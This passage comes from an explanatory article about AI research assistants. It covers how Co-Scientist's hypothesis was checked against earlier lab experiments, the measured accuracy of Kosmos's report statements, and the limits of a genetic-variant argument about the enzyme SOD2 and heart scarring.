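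The case is good evidence that a system like Co-Scientist can propose a correct hypothesis from published papers, but the justification for that hypothesis came from the laboratory's experiments. They were done before Co-Scientist gave its answer, but the system had not seen them, so they tested its hypothesis much as a new experiment would have. Without them, the researchers would have had a ranked list of five plausible ideas.

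The laboratory confirmations that Celik and Al-Hashimi mention were of "selected predictions" from Co-Scientist, so they do not give a success rate.

### Mining existing data

The American company Edison Scientific released Kosmos, an AI system, in November 2025. A user gives it a dataset and a general aim. It then works for up to 12 hours, reading papers and writing programs to analyse the data, and produces a report. Ludovico Mitchener and colleagues, who built Kosmos, measured its error rate by having scientists check 102 statements from three reports.

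| Type of statement | Share judged accurate |
|---|---|
| Results of data analysis | 85.5% |
| Claims from published papers | 82.1% |
| Interpretation combining the two | 57.9% |
| All statements | 79.4% |

About one in five of Kosmos's statements was wrong. If a conclusion depends on three statements and their errors are independent, the chance that all three are right is 0.794³, or about one half. Kosmos did worst at interpretation, the part closest to discovery.

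Mitchener and colleagues describe seven findings from Kosmos. Three matched results that other scientists had already reached but Kosmos had not read, and the other four were new. In one of the new findings, Kosmos used existing genetic data to argue that higher blood levels of the enzyme SOD2 reduce scarring of the heart. People inherit, more or less at random, gene variants that raise or lower SOD2 levels, so comparing people with different variants is a little like comparing groups in a randomized trial.

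This is stronger evidence than an ordinary correlation, but it assumes that the variants affect the heart only through the enzyme, which the data can't fully establish. The variants also act over a lifetime, so a drug started at age 60 might have a different effect. The case for suppressing extra heartbeats seemed equally reasonable, but a trial contradicted it.
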